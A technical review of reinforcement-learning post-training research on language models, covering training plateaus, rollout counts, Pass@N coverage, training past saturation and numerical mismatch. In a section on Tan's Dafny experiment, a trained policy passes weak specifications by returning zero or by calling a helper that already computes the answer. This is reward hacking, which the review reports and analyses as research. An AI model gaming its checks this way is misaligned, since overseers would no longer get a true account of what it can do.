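However, NVIDIA used a β of 0.0001. At that value the odds could rise by a factor of e^10,000, so the penalty would not keep the reward on any single prompt noticeably below its maximum. If the KL term did stall these runs, it must have done so in another way. For example, the reward gradients of different prompts may have partly cancelled each other while the penalty kept pulling the model towards the same reference policy.

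Rare outputs are another possibility. NVIDIA estimated the penalty for each sampled output as x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. This penalty raises the output's probability about as strongly as an advantage of β(x − 1) would, where β is the penalty's coefficient. The effect is negligible while the two policies nearly agree. But if the current policy samples an output that it gives a thousandth of the reference policy's probability, the effect equals that of an advantage of about 0.1, which is not negligible beside the reward. A policy that has moved far from its reference produces more of these outputs.

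The optimiser may also have been responsible. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a burst of large gradients makes later steps smaller for a while. Clearing the optimiser's record of past gradients removes this effect. Run 2 is the best evidence that resets help, because it kept run 1's data and settings, but the reference policy was replaced and the optimiser cleared at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

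Resets also make it easier for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward. *Scaling Up RL* says that the KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far and from overfitting to spurious reward signals. After several resets, the penalty only measures the distance from a recent copy of the policy, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

### Gains by domain

*Scaling Up RL* gives two slightly different sets of gains over the starting model, without explaining the difference.

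| Domain | Gain in the summary (percentage points) | Gain in the results section |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Programming | 13.9 | not given |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 54.8 | not given |

Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format. The starting model put its answers in the box notation common in mathematics instead of the tags that the puzzles required, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra, but it learned the right format easily. On harder puzzles, such as games and abstract pattern problems, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

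The researchers also used AIME 2024 and the other four validation sources to decide when to reset and what to change, then included the same benchmarks in the final results. This probably inflates the scores a little, but is unlikely to account for gains this large.

### More rollouts instead of more steps

After the eight runs, NVIDIA extended the training to about 3,000 steps, where the scores flattened again. It calls the method ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from this later checkpoint in two ways. A control kept the usual 16 rollouts per prompt, while the new method, BroRL, used 512 on the same hardware.

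| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 107 steps | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

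With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score was nearly flat between steps 225 and 535. The puzzle score lost most of its early gain, mainly because the score on algorithmic puzzles fell from 58.22 to 55.56. The code score kept rising slowly. Liu and colleagues describe this as stagnation and degradation, but after 535 steps all three scores were still slightly above those of the starting checkpoint. With 512 rollouts, all three scores rose at every measurement and had passed the control's best results after 107 steps.

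### The mass-balance argument

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of more rollouts with a theorem about how one update moves probability between correct and incorrect answers. They simplify the policy to a choice of a single token. Q_pos is the total probability of all correct tokens, and Q_neg is the total probability of all incorrect ones. The algorithm draws N tokens. Each correct token it draws gets a reward R_c, which is zero or more, and each incorrect one gets R_w, which is zero or less. Tokens that it does not draw get 0. The update then changes the probability of a correct answer by

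ΔQ_pos = (η/N) · [ (R_c − S_R)·Q_neg·A₂ + (S_R − R_w)·Q_pos·B₂ + S_R·(Q_pos·U_neg − Q_neg·U_pos) ]

where η is the learning rate. A₂ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct tokens in the sample, and B₂ is the same sum for the incorrect tokens in the sample. U_pos and U_neg are the corresponding sums for correct and incorrect tokens outside the sample. Because of the squares, each sum is larger when a few tokens hold most of the probability. S_R is the overall balance of rewards in the sample, with each token weighted by its probability, and it always lies between R_w and R_c.

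The first term, (R_c − S_R)·Q_neg·A₂, comes from the correct tokens in the sample. The update raises their probability, and some of that increase comes from incorrect tokens. This term is never negative.

The second term, (S_R − R_w)·Q_pos·B₂, comes from the incorrect tokens in the sample. The update lowers their probability, and some of that probability moves to correct tokens. This term is also never negative.

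The third term covers the unsampled tokens, and it can lower the probability of a correct answer. If S_R is positive, a token with a reward of 0 is below average, so the update pushes down every unsampled token, including the correct ones. This lowers the probability of a correct answer if the unsampled correct tokens are more concentrated than the unsampled incorrect ones. If S_R is negative, the update pushes all unsampled tokens up, which lowers that probability if the incorrect ones are more concentrated.

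More rollouts shrink the third term because fewer likely tokens go unsampled. A token with probability p is missed in all N draws with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p²(1 − p)^N on average to the sums for missed tokens. For any one token, this average is at most about 0.0019 with 16 draws and about 0.000002 with 512 draws, roughly 900 times smaller. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. With few draws per step, some correct tokens lost probability during training, but with very many draws, none did.

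The theorem covers one update to one choice on one prompt. A real response contains thousands of choices, and an update on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that the third term vanishes when S_R is zero, regardless of the number of draws. Real training subtracts the mean reward of each group, which should often keep S_R close to zero, so this harmful term may already be small with 16 rollouts.

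A simpler possible explanation for why more rollouts could end a plateau is that they produce more mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, moving from 16 rollouts to 512 raises the share of mixed groups from 1.6% to about 40%. At a pass rate of 0.99, the share rises from 15% to more than 99%. Problems that gave no training signal at 16 rollouts can therefore start to provide one again. In the actual runs, 62% of the generated rollouts belonged to usable groups with 512 rollouts per prompt, compared with 41% with 16.

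### Was it the number of rollouts?

The BroRL and control runs differed in more than the number of rollouts per prompt. Each BroRL step trained on 65,536 rollouts from 128 prompts, while each control step trained on 8,192 rollouts from 512 prompts. Liu and colleagues also raised BroRL's learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, to about 2.8 times the control's. With 512 rollouts per prompt, BroRL generated samples about twice as fast because large groups make better use of the GPUs. After 107 BroRL steps and 535 control steps, the two runs had generated similar numbers of rollouts, but BroRL had trained on about 60% more because it discarded fewer.

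Batch size is a serious rival explanation, because it affected the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' runs more than the number of rollouts per problem did. But they tried at most 32 rollouts per problem, so their result does not refute BroRL. A control with 16 rollouts on each of 4,096 prompts would match BroRL's batch size and could distinguish between the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues also widened the context window from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for the continued training. This change seems to have applied to the control run too, based on the paper's description. If so, it does not affect the comparison between the two runs, but it may account for part of the gain that both made over the starting checkpoint.

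The differences are small in any case. Of BroRL's final gain of 1.34 points in mathematics, 1.32 come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and 0.02 from the other five benchmarks combined. Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods after about 140 hours on more than 10,000 test problems, and BroRL scored 0.33 percentage points higher on average. A t-test paired by problem gave t = 4.84, so the difference is very unlikely to come from the choice of test problems. However, the test compares only one trained policy from each method, and repeating the training might change the result by more than 0.33 points. Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs varied by several times that much, although they used a different model and recipe.

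Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration and was not a fundamental limit. A quite different run supports the second claim. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model on mathematics with a single fixed recipe that had no KL penalty, resets, length penalty or filter for saturated prompts. The training reward rose steadily over 4,380 steps, without any long plateau. The final policy averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.08% for the extended ProRL model, and He and colleagues estimate that the run used half as many tokens.

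The JustRL run used only 8 rollouts per prompt, which makes it hard to believe that 16 are too few to keep improving. It also reached its score without most of the interventions in NVIDIA's eight runs, and its responses shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 without a length penalty. The comparison is not quite fair to NVIDIA, whose model divided its training among five domains. The JustRL curve was also still rising when training ended, so the run doesn't show how that recipe behaves on a plateau. Still, the JustRL result and the recipe-dependent ceilings of the larger runs together make it likely that NVIDIA's plateaus came more from the recipe and the mix of data than from the model.

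### New ability or a different weighting

A higher pass rate can mean the model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it more reliably finds solutions it used to find occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only made existing solutions more likely, the original (base) model should catch up given enough attempts.

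ProRL argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which shares several authors with BroRL, tested NVIDIA's model with very large numbers of attempts and found more losses than gains in what it could solve. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once (93.3%), and the trained model solved 25 (83.3%). On some puzzles, including box-moving and a large graph-colouring task, the trained model found solutions that the base model never did. On others, such as counting legs and working out family relationships, it did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems when given many. On a hard version of graph colouring, its single-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the base model, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts stayed about the same.

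Coverage on AIME is a weak measure of ability at such large budgets. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one in 8,192 attempts. This gives a model with widely varying answers an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. The problem is worse on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. A model that misses such a question 1,024 times in a row is probably confident in a wrong answer, so a drop in coverage there reflects a loss of variety more than of knowledge.

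Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with up to 1,024 attempts on six benchmarks. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from their forecasting experiments and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows the Qwen model before and after training on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
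| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but Pass@1024 fell on half of them. The two AIME results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each depends on two questions, and in three of those four cases the model that solved the question did so in only one to three of its 1,024 attempts. Neither change was statistically significant in Cheng and colleagues' own test.

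BoxNet is better evidence, because a valid plan for moving several boxes to their targets is hard to guess. Coverage there rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training data also included programming problems. Gemma's coverage rose from 16% to 30%, although its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its original success rate on that problem was very probably below 0.3%, so for practical purposes the trained model had gained an ability.

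Even this does not settle whether the ability was new in a stricter sense. Suppose the base model uses the right method once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. Pass@1024 then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, although training has only made an existing method more common. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often a policy uses its existing strategies can raise or lower coverage. The effect depends on whether the policy solves the affected problems about once in N attempts. Since a language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, the dispute is partly about how rare a solution must be before it counts as absent.

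Another way to look for new ability is to compare the models' methods. Cheng and colleagues took 16 responses from the Qwen model before training and 16 after it on each of 240 questions, and had another language model group them by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 base responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a faster binary search.

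The 12.7% is an upper estimate of how much was new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses has a 44% chance of missing it. A second sample of 16 from the base model would also contain some strategies that were missing from the first.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why coverage shrinks. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. In the training curves for the smallest model, the average pass rate rose steadily, but Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The policy learns only from responses it samples, so common correct solutions get most of the reinforcement and rare ones get little or none. Updates on one problem also lowered the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems, and this effect grew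 as training went on. They call it negative interference, and the checkpoints where it was stronger also lost more coverage.

BroRL's theorem doesn't cover this kind of harm, because it applies to a single prompt. Liu and colleagues note that Pass@N on a prompt must rise if the probability of a correct answer rises, but on the real model they measured only pass rates. It is still unknown whether 512 rollouts per prompt protect coverage on other problems.

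Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the usual KL penalty preserves variety, which is one of NVIDIA's stated reasons for using it. The penalty is averaged over the current policy's responses, so it increases little when the policy abandons a solution that the reference policy used to produce. They instead averaged the penalty over the base model's responses and trained only on problems where the policy's single most likely answer was wrong. Their results show that reinforcement learning does not have to shrink coverage. On the Minerva science and mathematics benchmark, ordinary GRPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's Pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%, while their method raised it to 71.7%, with a slightly higher Pass@1 than GRPO.

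Differences in training length might reconcile some of these findings. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. Cheng and colleagues' coverage results come from only 200 steps, so they can't test the claim about prolonged training. NVIDIA's model is a better test because its eight-run version trained for about 2,450 steps, according to He and colleagues. Its new solutions on some puzzles fit the idea of late expansion, but its losses on AIME 2024 and several other puzzles do not. Comparing the finished model with the base model also can't show when the changes happened. That would require measuring Pass@N at many points along one long run, including periods when the pass rate was flat.

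## Training on a single problem after it has been solved

Wang and colleagues trained a model on one mathematics problem for up to 2,000 steps, continuing after it had reached close to full training reward. This tests what further training does when the reward can barely increase. NVIDIA's runs did not test this, because their validation scores plateaued while the policy still failed many of its training prompts.

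### One problem, 1,024 attempts per step

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each batch held 128 copies of the same problem, and the policy generated 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. GRPO compared the rollouts within each group of 8. The objective also included a small KL penalty, weight decay and a small entropy bonus.

The first problem is to find a wind speed, given the pressure on a sail. The calculation ends with the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model usually reached the last step. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8, so the run partly taught the model to reproduce a rounding error. This did little harm, as the test scores were about the same with the key corrected to 12.7.

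The 3.4-point rise in average test score described earlier came from the sail run, between steps 100 and 1,540, after training accuracy had saturated. In a run on a second problem, from geometry, training accuracy also saturated before step 100, and the average score on the same six mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call such gains after saturation post-saturation generalisation.

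Both gains are probably somewhat too high, because steps 1,540 and 2,000 had the best test averages among checkpoints the researchers saved every 20 steps. The scores are also sensitive to small numerical changes. Storing the untrained model in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised its average from 17.6% to 19.6%.

The geometry run gained 9.9 points after step 500, which is too much to dismiss as noise. But it started from a low base, since it ended at 35.7% and so must have been at about 25.8% at step 500. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues rewarded any final answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, and the average reached 29.2%. Some of the late gain on the geometry problem may therefore come from learning to present answers in a form the checker can read.

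That explanation works less well for the sail problem. The table shows how the model trained on that problem performed on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, over the course of training. A second language model also judged whether each response contained the right answer anywhere.

| Step | Accuracy, automatic checker | Accuracy, second model | Responses with the answer in the expected box |
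|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 35.8% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 57.2% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 71.8% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 74.6% | 94.2% |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement had happened by step 60, while the policy was also learning to finish its responses in the right format. The untrained model often repeated itself at the end of a response instead of giving a final answer. After step 60, the share of boxed answers fell slightly, but accuracy rose another 4.2 points, or 21 problems. The gain is small, though both grading methods show it.

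### Nonsense with a correct answer

The policy's responses to the sail problem changed far more than its test scores did. At step 500 it wrote an ordinary solution, and by step 1,300 it was writing longer solutions in a variety of styles. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the responses began to break down. At step 1,860 the correct calculation was mixed with unrelated words, bits of code and several languages. On the geometry problem, the breakdown began after about 1,800 steps.

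Responses to test problems stayed readable. On one algebra problem, the policy tried a different method at step 1,860 than it had at step 1,300. Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in its test responses, especially after about step 1,250. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more self-checking, although we can't tell from word counts whether the checks caught any mistakes.

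Training reward stayed near its maximum throughout, because the checker graded only the final answer. This is the clearest case so far of a policy changing drastically while its training reward is flat. The responses still contained the correct calculation, so it is not a clear case of reward hacking. A developer who watched only the reward and the test scores would have missed the change.

### Where the gradient comes from

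Wang and colleagues point out that training accuracy on the sail problem was not exactly 100%, because the entropy bonus encourages varied responses and some of these are wrong. If the policy solved the problem every time, there would be no reward gradient. The researchers also measured the size of the policy-gradient term, the part of the objective that depends on reward, and found that it stayed above zero after step 100.

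With 1,024 attempts per step, even a very reliable policy fails occasionally. The following figures assume that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Pass rate on the problem | Mixed groups per step, out of 128 | Chance of at least one failure in a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 10% |

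A single failure in a group of 8 gets an advantage of −2.65, and each of the 7 successes gets +0.38. At a pass rate of 0.999, the policy still receives about one such correction per step, or about 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards responses it seldom writes, and these corrections from the reward push it away from those that lead to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the solved problem therefore limits exploration, because the policy can try new ways of reasoning but keeps only those that still solve the problem. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

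The same hypothesis would explain the nonsense. Unrelated words raise entropy, and they don't lower the reward as long as the final answer is still 12.8, so training doesn't correct them. It is less clear why the policy wrote nonsense only on the training problem.

### Removing one term at a time

Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different combinations of the objective's terms to see which were responsible. The table gives each run's best score on each benchmark.

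| Terms in the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| All four, including the entropy bonus | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Policy gradient and entropy bonus | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% | 8.8% |

Most of the total gain comes from the policy gradient, and weight decay and the KL penalty make little difference. This distinguishes the result from grokking, which depends strongly on weight decay. In grokking, a neural network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data.

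The gain after saturation depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, which makes them more varied, added another 0.8. Tripling the bonus from its standard setting lowered scores slightly. A recipe without an entropy bonus might therefore show little or no learning after saturation.

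Training on the entropy bonus alone, without any reward, also raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, but the score then quickly fell to zero as the outputs became random. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early rise came from better formatting. So the bonus may help after saturation in two ways, by producing failures for the reward to correct and by changing the policy directly. Switching off the policy gradient at step 100 while keeping the bonus would help separate these effects.

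### Other problems, other models

The benefit of continued training varied with the training problem. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 14 problems, using one problem per run. In four runs, the MATH500 score peaked after step 1,000, at between 71.8% and 74.4%. In six others, it peaked by step 240, and in one of those at step 20. Two of those six runs produced almost no reward, because one problem had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard.

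The amount of reasoning in the problem seems to matter. When the researchers reduced the sail problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, the six-benchmark average reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. A longer problem gives the policy more ways to vary its solution, which fits the idea that the reward filters varied attempts.

Two other models did not show this late improvement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200 in almost every set-up. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for NVIDIA's runs, got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16 problems. Long improvement from training on a single solved problem may therefore be partly specific to the Qwen mathematics models, whose scores rise a great deal once they learn to finish an answer.

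### Writing failures on purpose

In the one-problem runs, failures came from chance and the entropy bonus. Yang and colleagues instead deliberately made the policy produce failures. This method worked best on their set of about 4,300 already solved problems. ScaleRL permanently drops problems of this kind.

For each problem, they added an instruction asking the policy to write an incorrect solution. They grouped two of these incorrect solutions with six correct ones. Each incorrect solution gets an advantage of −1.73 and each correct one +0.58, so the problem gives a gradient even if the policy would never fail it without that instruction.

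They also tried two other ways of producing failures. One kept a correct solution and changed only its final answer. The other gave the policy the beginning of a solution and made it continue towards a chosen wrong answer. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the larger model's score on AIME 2025.

| Failing rollouts | Average, 1.7B | Average, 4B | AIME 2025, 4B |
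|---|---|---|---|
| None added (plain GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 | 27.40 |
| Correct solution, answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 | 3.96 |
| Solution steered to a wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 | 13.65 |
| Wrong solution written from scratch | 31.53 | 41.22 | 25.52 |

Changing only the answer reduced the larger model's AIME 2025 score to nearly zero. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the update probably made the correct reasoning less likely along with the false answer, and the real successes did not offset this. A nonzero gradient on a saturated prompt can therefore be worse than no gradient. The gradient can help only if the reasoning in the failures differs from the reasoning in the successes.

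The method also helped when only part of the training data was saturated. When 40% of the problems were saturated, the average rose from 37.97 with plain GRPO to 39.78. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on saturated problems, the gain was smaller, from 24.97 to 25.63.

Yang and colleagues then periodically looked during training for problems that the policy had newly learned to solve every time, and began writing failures for those as well. By step 80 they had found 443 such problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7% over the same period.

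The 443 problems are an example of how quickly a training set can saturate, but the rise on AIME 2025 is weak evidence for the method. Yang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not describe a matching run without the added failures. In their main experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO raised AIME 2025 accuracy by about 14 points and scored slightly higher at the end than the version with deliberately wrong solutions.

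### Stopping when training reward saturates

A developer could stop each run when its training reward saturates. The one-problem runs test this rule because they continued well past that point. Stopping at step 100 would have lost the Qwen model a few points of test accuracy, but would have been about right for the DeepSeek model. Yang and colleagues' runs also suggest that solved problems can still be useful, although many of their problems were probably only close to solved.

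Continuing to train on the sail problem gained 3.4 points but took more than 14 times as many steps. Wang and colleagues note that training on one problem does not save computation and may require more.

Runs on larger sets of problems may never reach saturation. Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, had not saturated by step 2,000. Its test scores had stalled at about step 1,000, when the policy had gone through the whole set about 106 times. A developer who kept training to step 2,000 while waiting for saturation would have doubled the length of the run for almost no benefit.

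Training on the larger set reached a best average of 35.9%, compared with 35.7% for the geometry problem alone and 35.0% for the sail problem alone. The late gains on one problem therefore only brought the policy to about the same level as ordinary training. This suggests that training past saturation was a slow way to reach a level the model could reach anyway, rather than a way to reveal some special ability.

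Training accuracy on the 1,209 problems also had a natural limit below 100%, because at least one problem had a wrong answer key and the policy could raise its score on such a problem only by learning the wrong answer. In another experiment, training on a wrong answer that the model could learn gave a lower MATH500 score than training with no reward. When the researchers changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, which the model sometimes guessed, training accuracy still saturated, but the best MATH500 score was only 57.0%. When they used an answer that the model never guessed, so that it received no reward, the score reached 64.4%.

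Developers also can't choose between problem sets by comparing their training rewards. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, compared ways of choosing training problems in 58 GRPO runs on Qwen mathematics models. The set with the lowest training reward led to the best results on new problems. This doesn't mean that low reward is good in itself, because harder problems naturally earn less reward.

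Reward can also climb while test accuracy falls, as happened for 1,302 steps in a run that Verma (2026) mentions in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. His first advice for this situation is to look at each component of the reward and examine the model's behaviour.

A milder version occurred in a programming experiment. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The run used 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks, with no KL penalty.

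| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the last 70 steps as overfitting, and by then the policy had gone through the training tasks about 13 times. However, the drop in validation reward is equivalent to failing only about 11 more of the 265 tasks, each attempted once. Step 430 also had the best score of roughly 100 evaluations, so somewhat lower scores afterward are to be expected. Training reward was still rising, so the run shows how training and validation reward can diverge, but not what happens after training reward flattens.

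Even the validation reward overstated what the policy had learned. Tan inspected a small sample of validation responses and found that some specifications were too weak. One required only that the result be at least zero, and the policy passed by returning zero. Others included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the policy called it. The validation tasks had the same kinds of flaws as the training tasks, so a high score on them could have come from these shortcuts.

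Tan then removed tasks with poor specifications and trained again on 919 of those that remained. Validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. This time training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090. Overfitting can't explain a decline on the training tasks, so something else had gone wrong.

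## Runs that break down late

Tan's second run ended with training reward and validation reward falling together. Many other runs have ended similarly, and researchers have linked these falls to responses that grow too long, small numerical disagreements between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model on them, and policies whose answers become too alike. Some runs collapsed after thousands of steps, but others did so within the first 120, while scores were still climbing, so a collapse doesn't always mean that training went on too long.

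### Responses that run out of room

Developers cap the length of a response, partly because a few very long responses can hold up a whole batch. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, the policy had 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. A response that is unfinished when it reaches the limit is truncated.

Truncation can make a healthy run fail within a few steps. Rollouts grow longer during training, so more of them reach the length limit and are cut off. Khatri and colleagues left truncated rollouts out of the batch, so each update averaged over fewer rollouts and became noisier. With 768 rollouts per step, truncation rates of 10% to 15% typically destabilised training. Performance then fell and did not recover unless the researchers intervened.

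| Run | Truncated responses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early baseline | Above 10% | Unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's | Rising | Unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per step | Under 5% for more than 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, 2,048 rollouts per step | Occasionally near 7% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, responses of up to 32,000 tokens | Brief peak near 4%, then under 2% | Stable |
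| ScaleRL, larger model (Scout) | Always under 2% | Stable |

The first 1,000 steps of most runs took about 1,500 GPU-hours. At that pace, the baseline failed after roughly 2,300 steps and the GRPO recipe after roughly 4,000. Both are among the latest breakdowns described here.

The smaller batch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing 15% of 768 rollouts leaves 653, and a ScaleRL run with 512 rollouts per step reached nearly the same asymptote as the run with 768. Which rollouts are removed may matter more than how many. Long responses probably come disproportionately from hard problems, so truncation removes the attempts the policy could learn most from. An update that ignores truncated rollouts also doesn't penalize overlong responses.

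Truncation may also be partly a symptom of poor updates. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers doesn't directly shorten responses, but it extended stable training to about 6,000 GPU-hours. Switching to the CISPO loss extended it to about 7,000. If better updates delay the failure, poor updates probably helped cause it, and they may also have lengthened the responses. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the truncation rate as a warning sign, which makes sense whether truncation is a cause or a symptom.

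ScaleRL controls length by interrupting the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, inserting a sentence that says time is up and the model should give its answer. This worked especially well with Scout, perhaps because larger models follow instructions better. A length penalty that started at 12,000 tokens and reached −1 at 14,000 did not improve performance.

### Two programs, two probabilities

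Most large training systems run the policy in two programs. A sampling program, built for speed, generates the rollouts, and a training program computes the gradient. Both use the same weights, so they should give each token the same probability. In practice the probabilities differ slightly, because a computer rounds the result of every addition, which means the order of the additions can change the total. If it adds two tiny numbers to a large one separately, rounding may erase both, but if it adds them together first, their sum may be large enough to affect the total. The two programs add in different orders, and a single program may change its order when the batch size changes.

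*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the training-inference mismatch for a token as

δ = log π_train(token) − log π_sample(token)

where π_train and π_sample are the probabilities that the training and sampling programs assign to it. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average size of δ was small, but in some batches the largest value was close to 1, which means that the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. The disagreement can even change which token is most likely. In one response to a competition problem, the sampling program continued "The problem states" with the word "that", while the training program preferred a colon and a line break.

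These errors matter because GRPO weights each token by an importance ratio,

ratio = π_now(token) / π_old(token)

where π_now is the current policy and π_old is the version that wrote the rollout. The ratio corrects for the fact that the policy has changed since then. The clipping rule also uses it to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

Suppose the sampling program drew a token with probability 0.10, but the training program gives the same token a probability of 0.20 before any update. The correct weight is 2, because the training program's policy would produce the token twice as often as the sampling program does. Many systems recompute π_old in the training program. The numerator and denominator are then both 0.20, so the ratio is 1 even though the mismatch remains.

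Other systems take π_old directly from the sampling program, a method known as bypass. The ratio is then 2, as it should be, but the clipping rule treats it as if training had doubled the token's probability, even though the policy has not changed and the difference is numerical error. With a typical upper limit of 1.2, the token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and contributes at double weight if its advantage is negative.

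Longer responses make the problem worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error in the gradient is at most C·T², where T is the length of the response and C depends on the mismatch per token. The limit grows with the square of the length because each token can push the text slightly further from what the training program would have generated, and the gradient adds up the drift at every position. If responses become three times as long, the limit becomes nine times as high, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

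### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts, and the model uses only those with the highest scores. This saves computation, but if two experts are almost tied for the last available slot, a rounding error can decide which one the model uses, and their outputs may be quite different. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a rounding error can't change which weights it uses.

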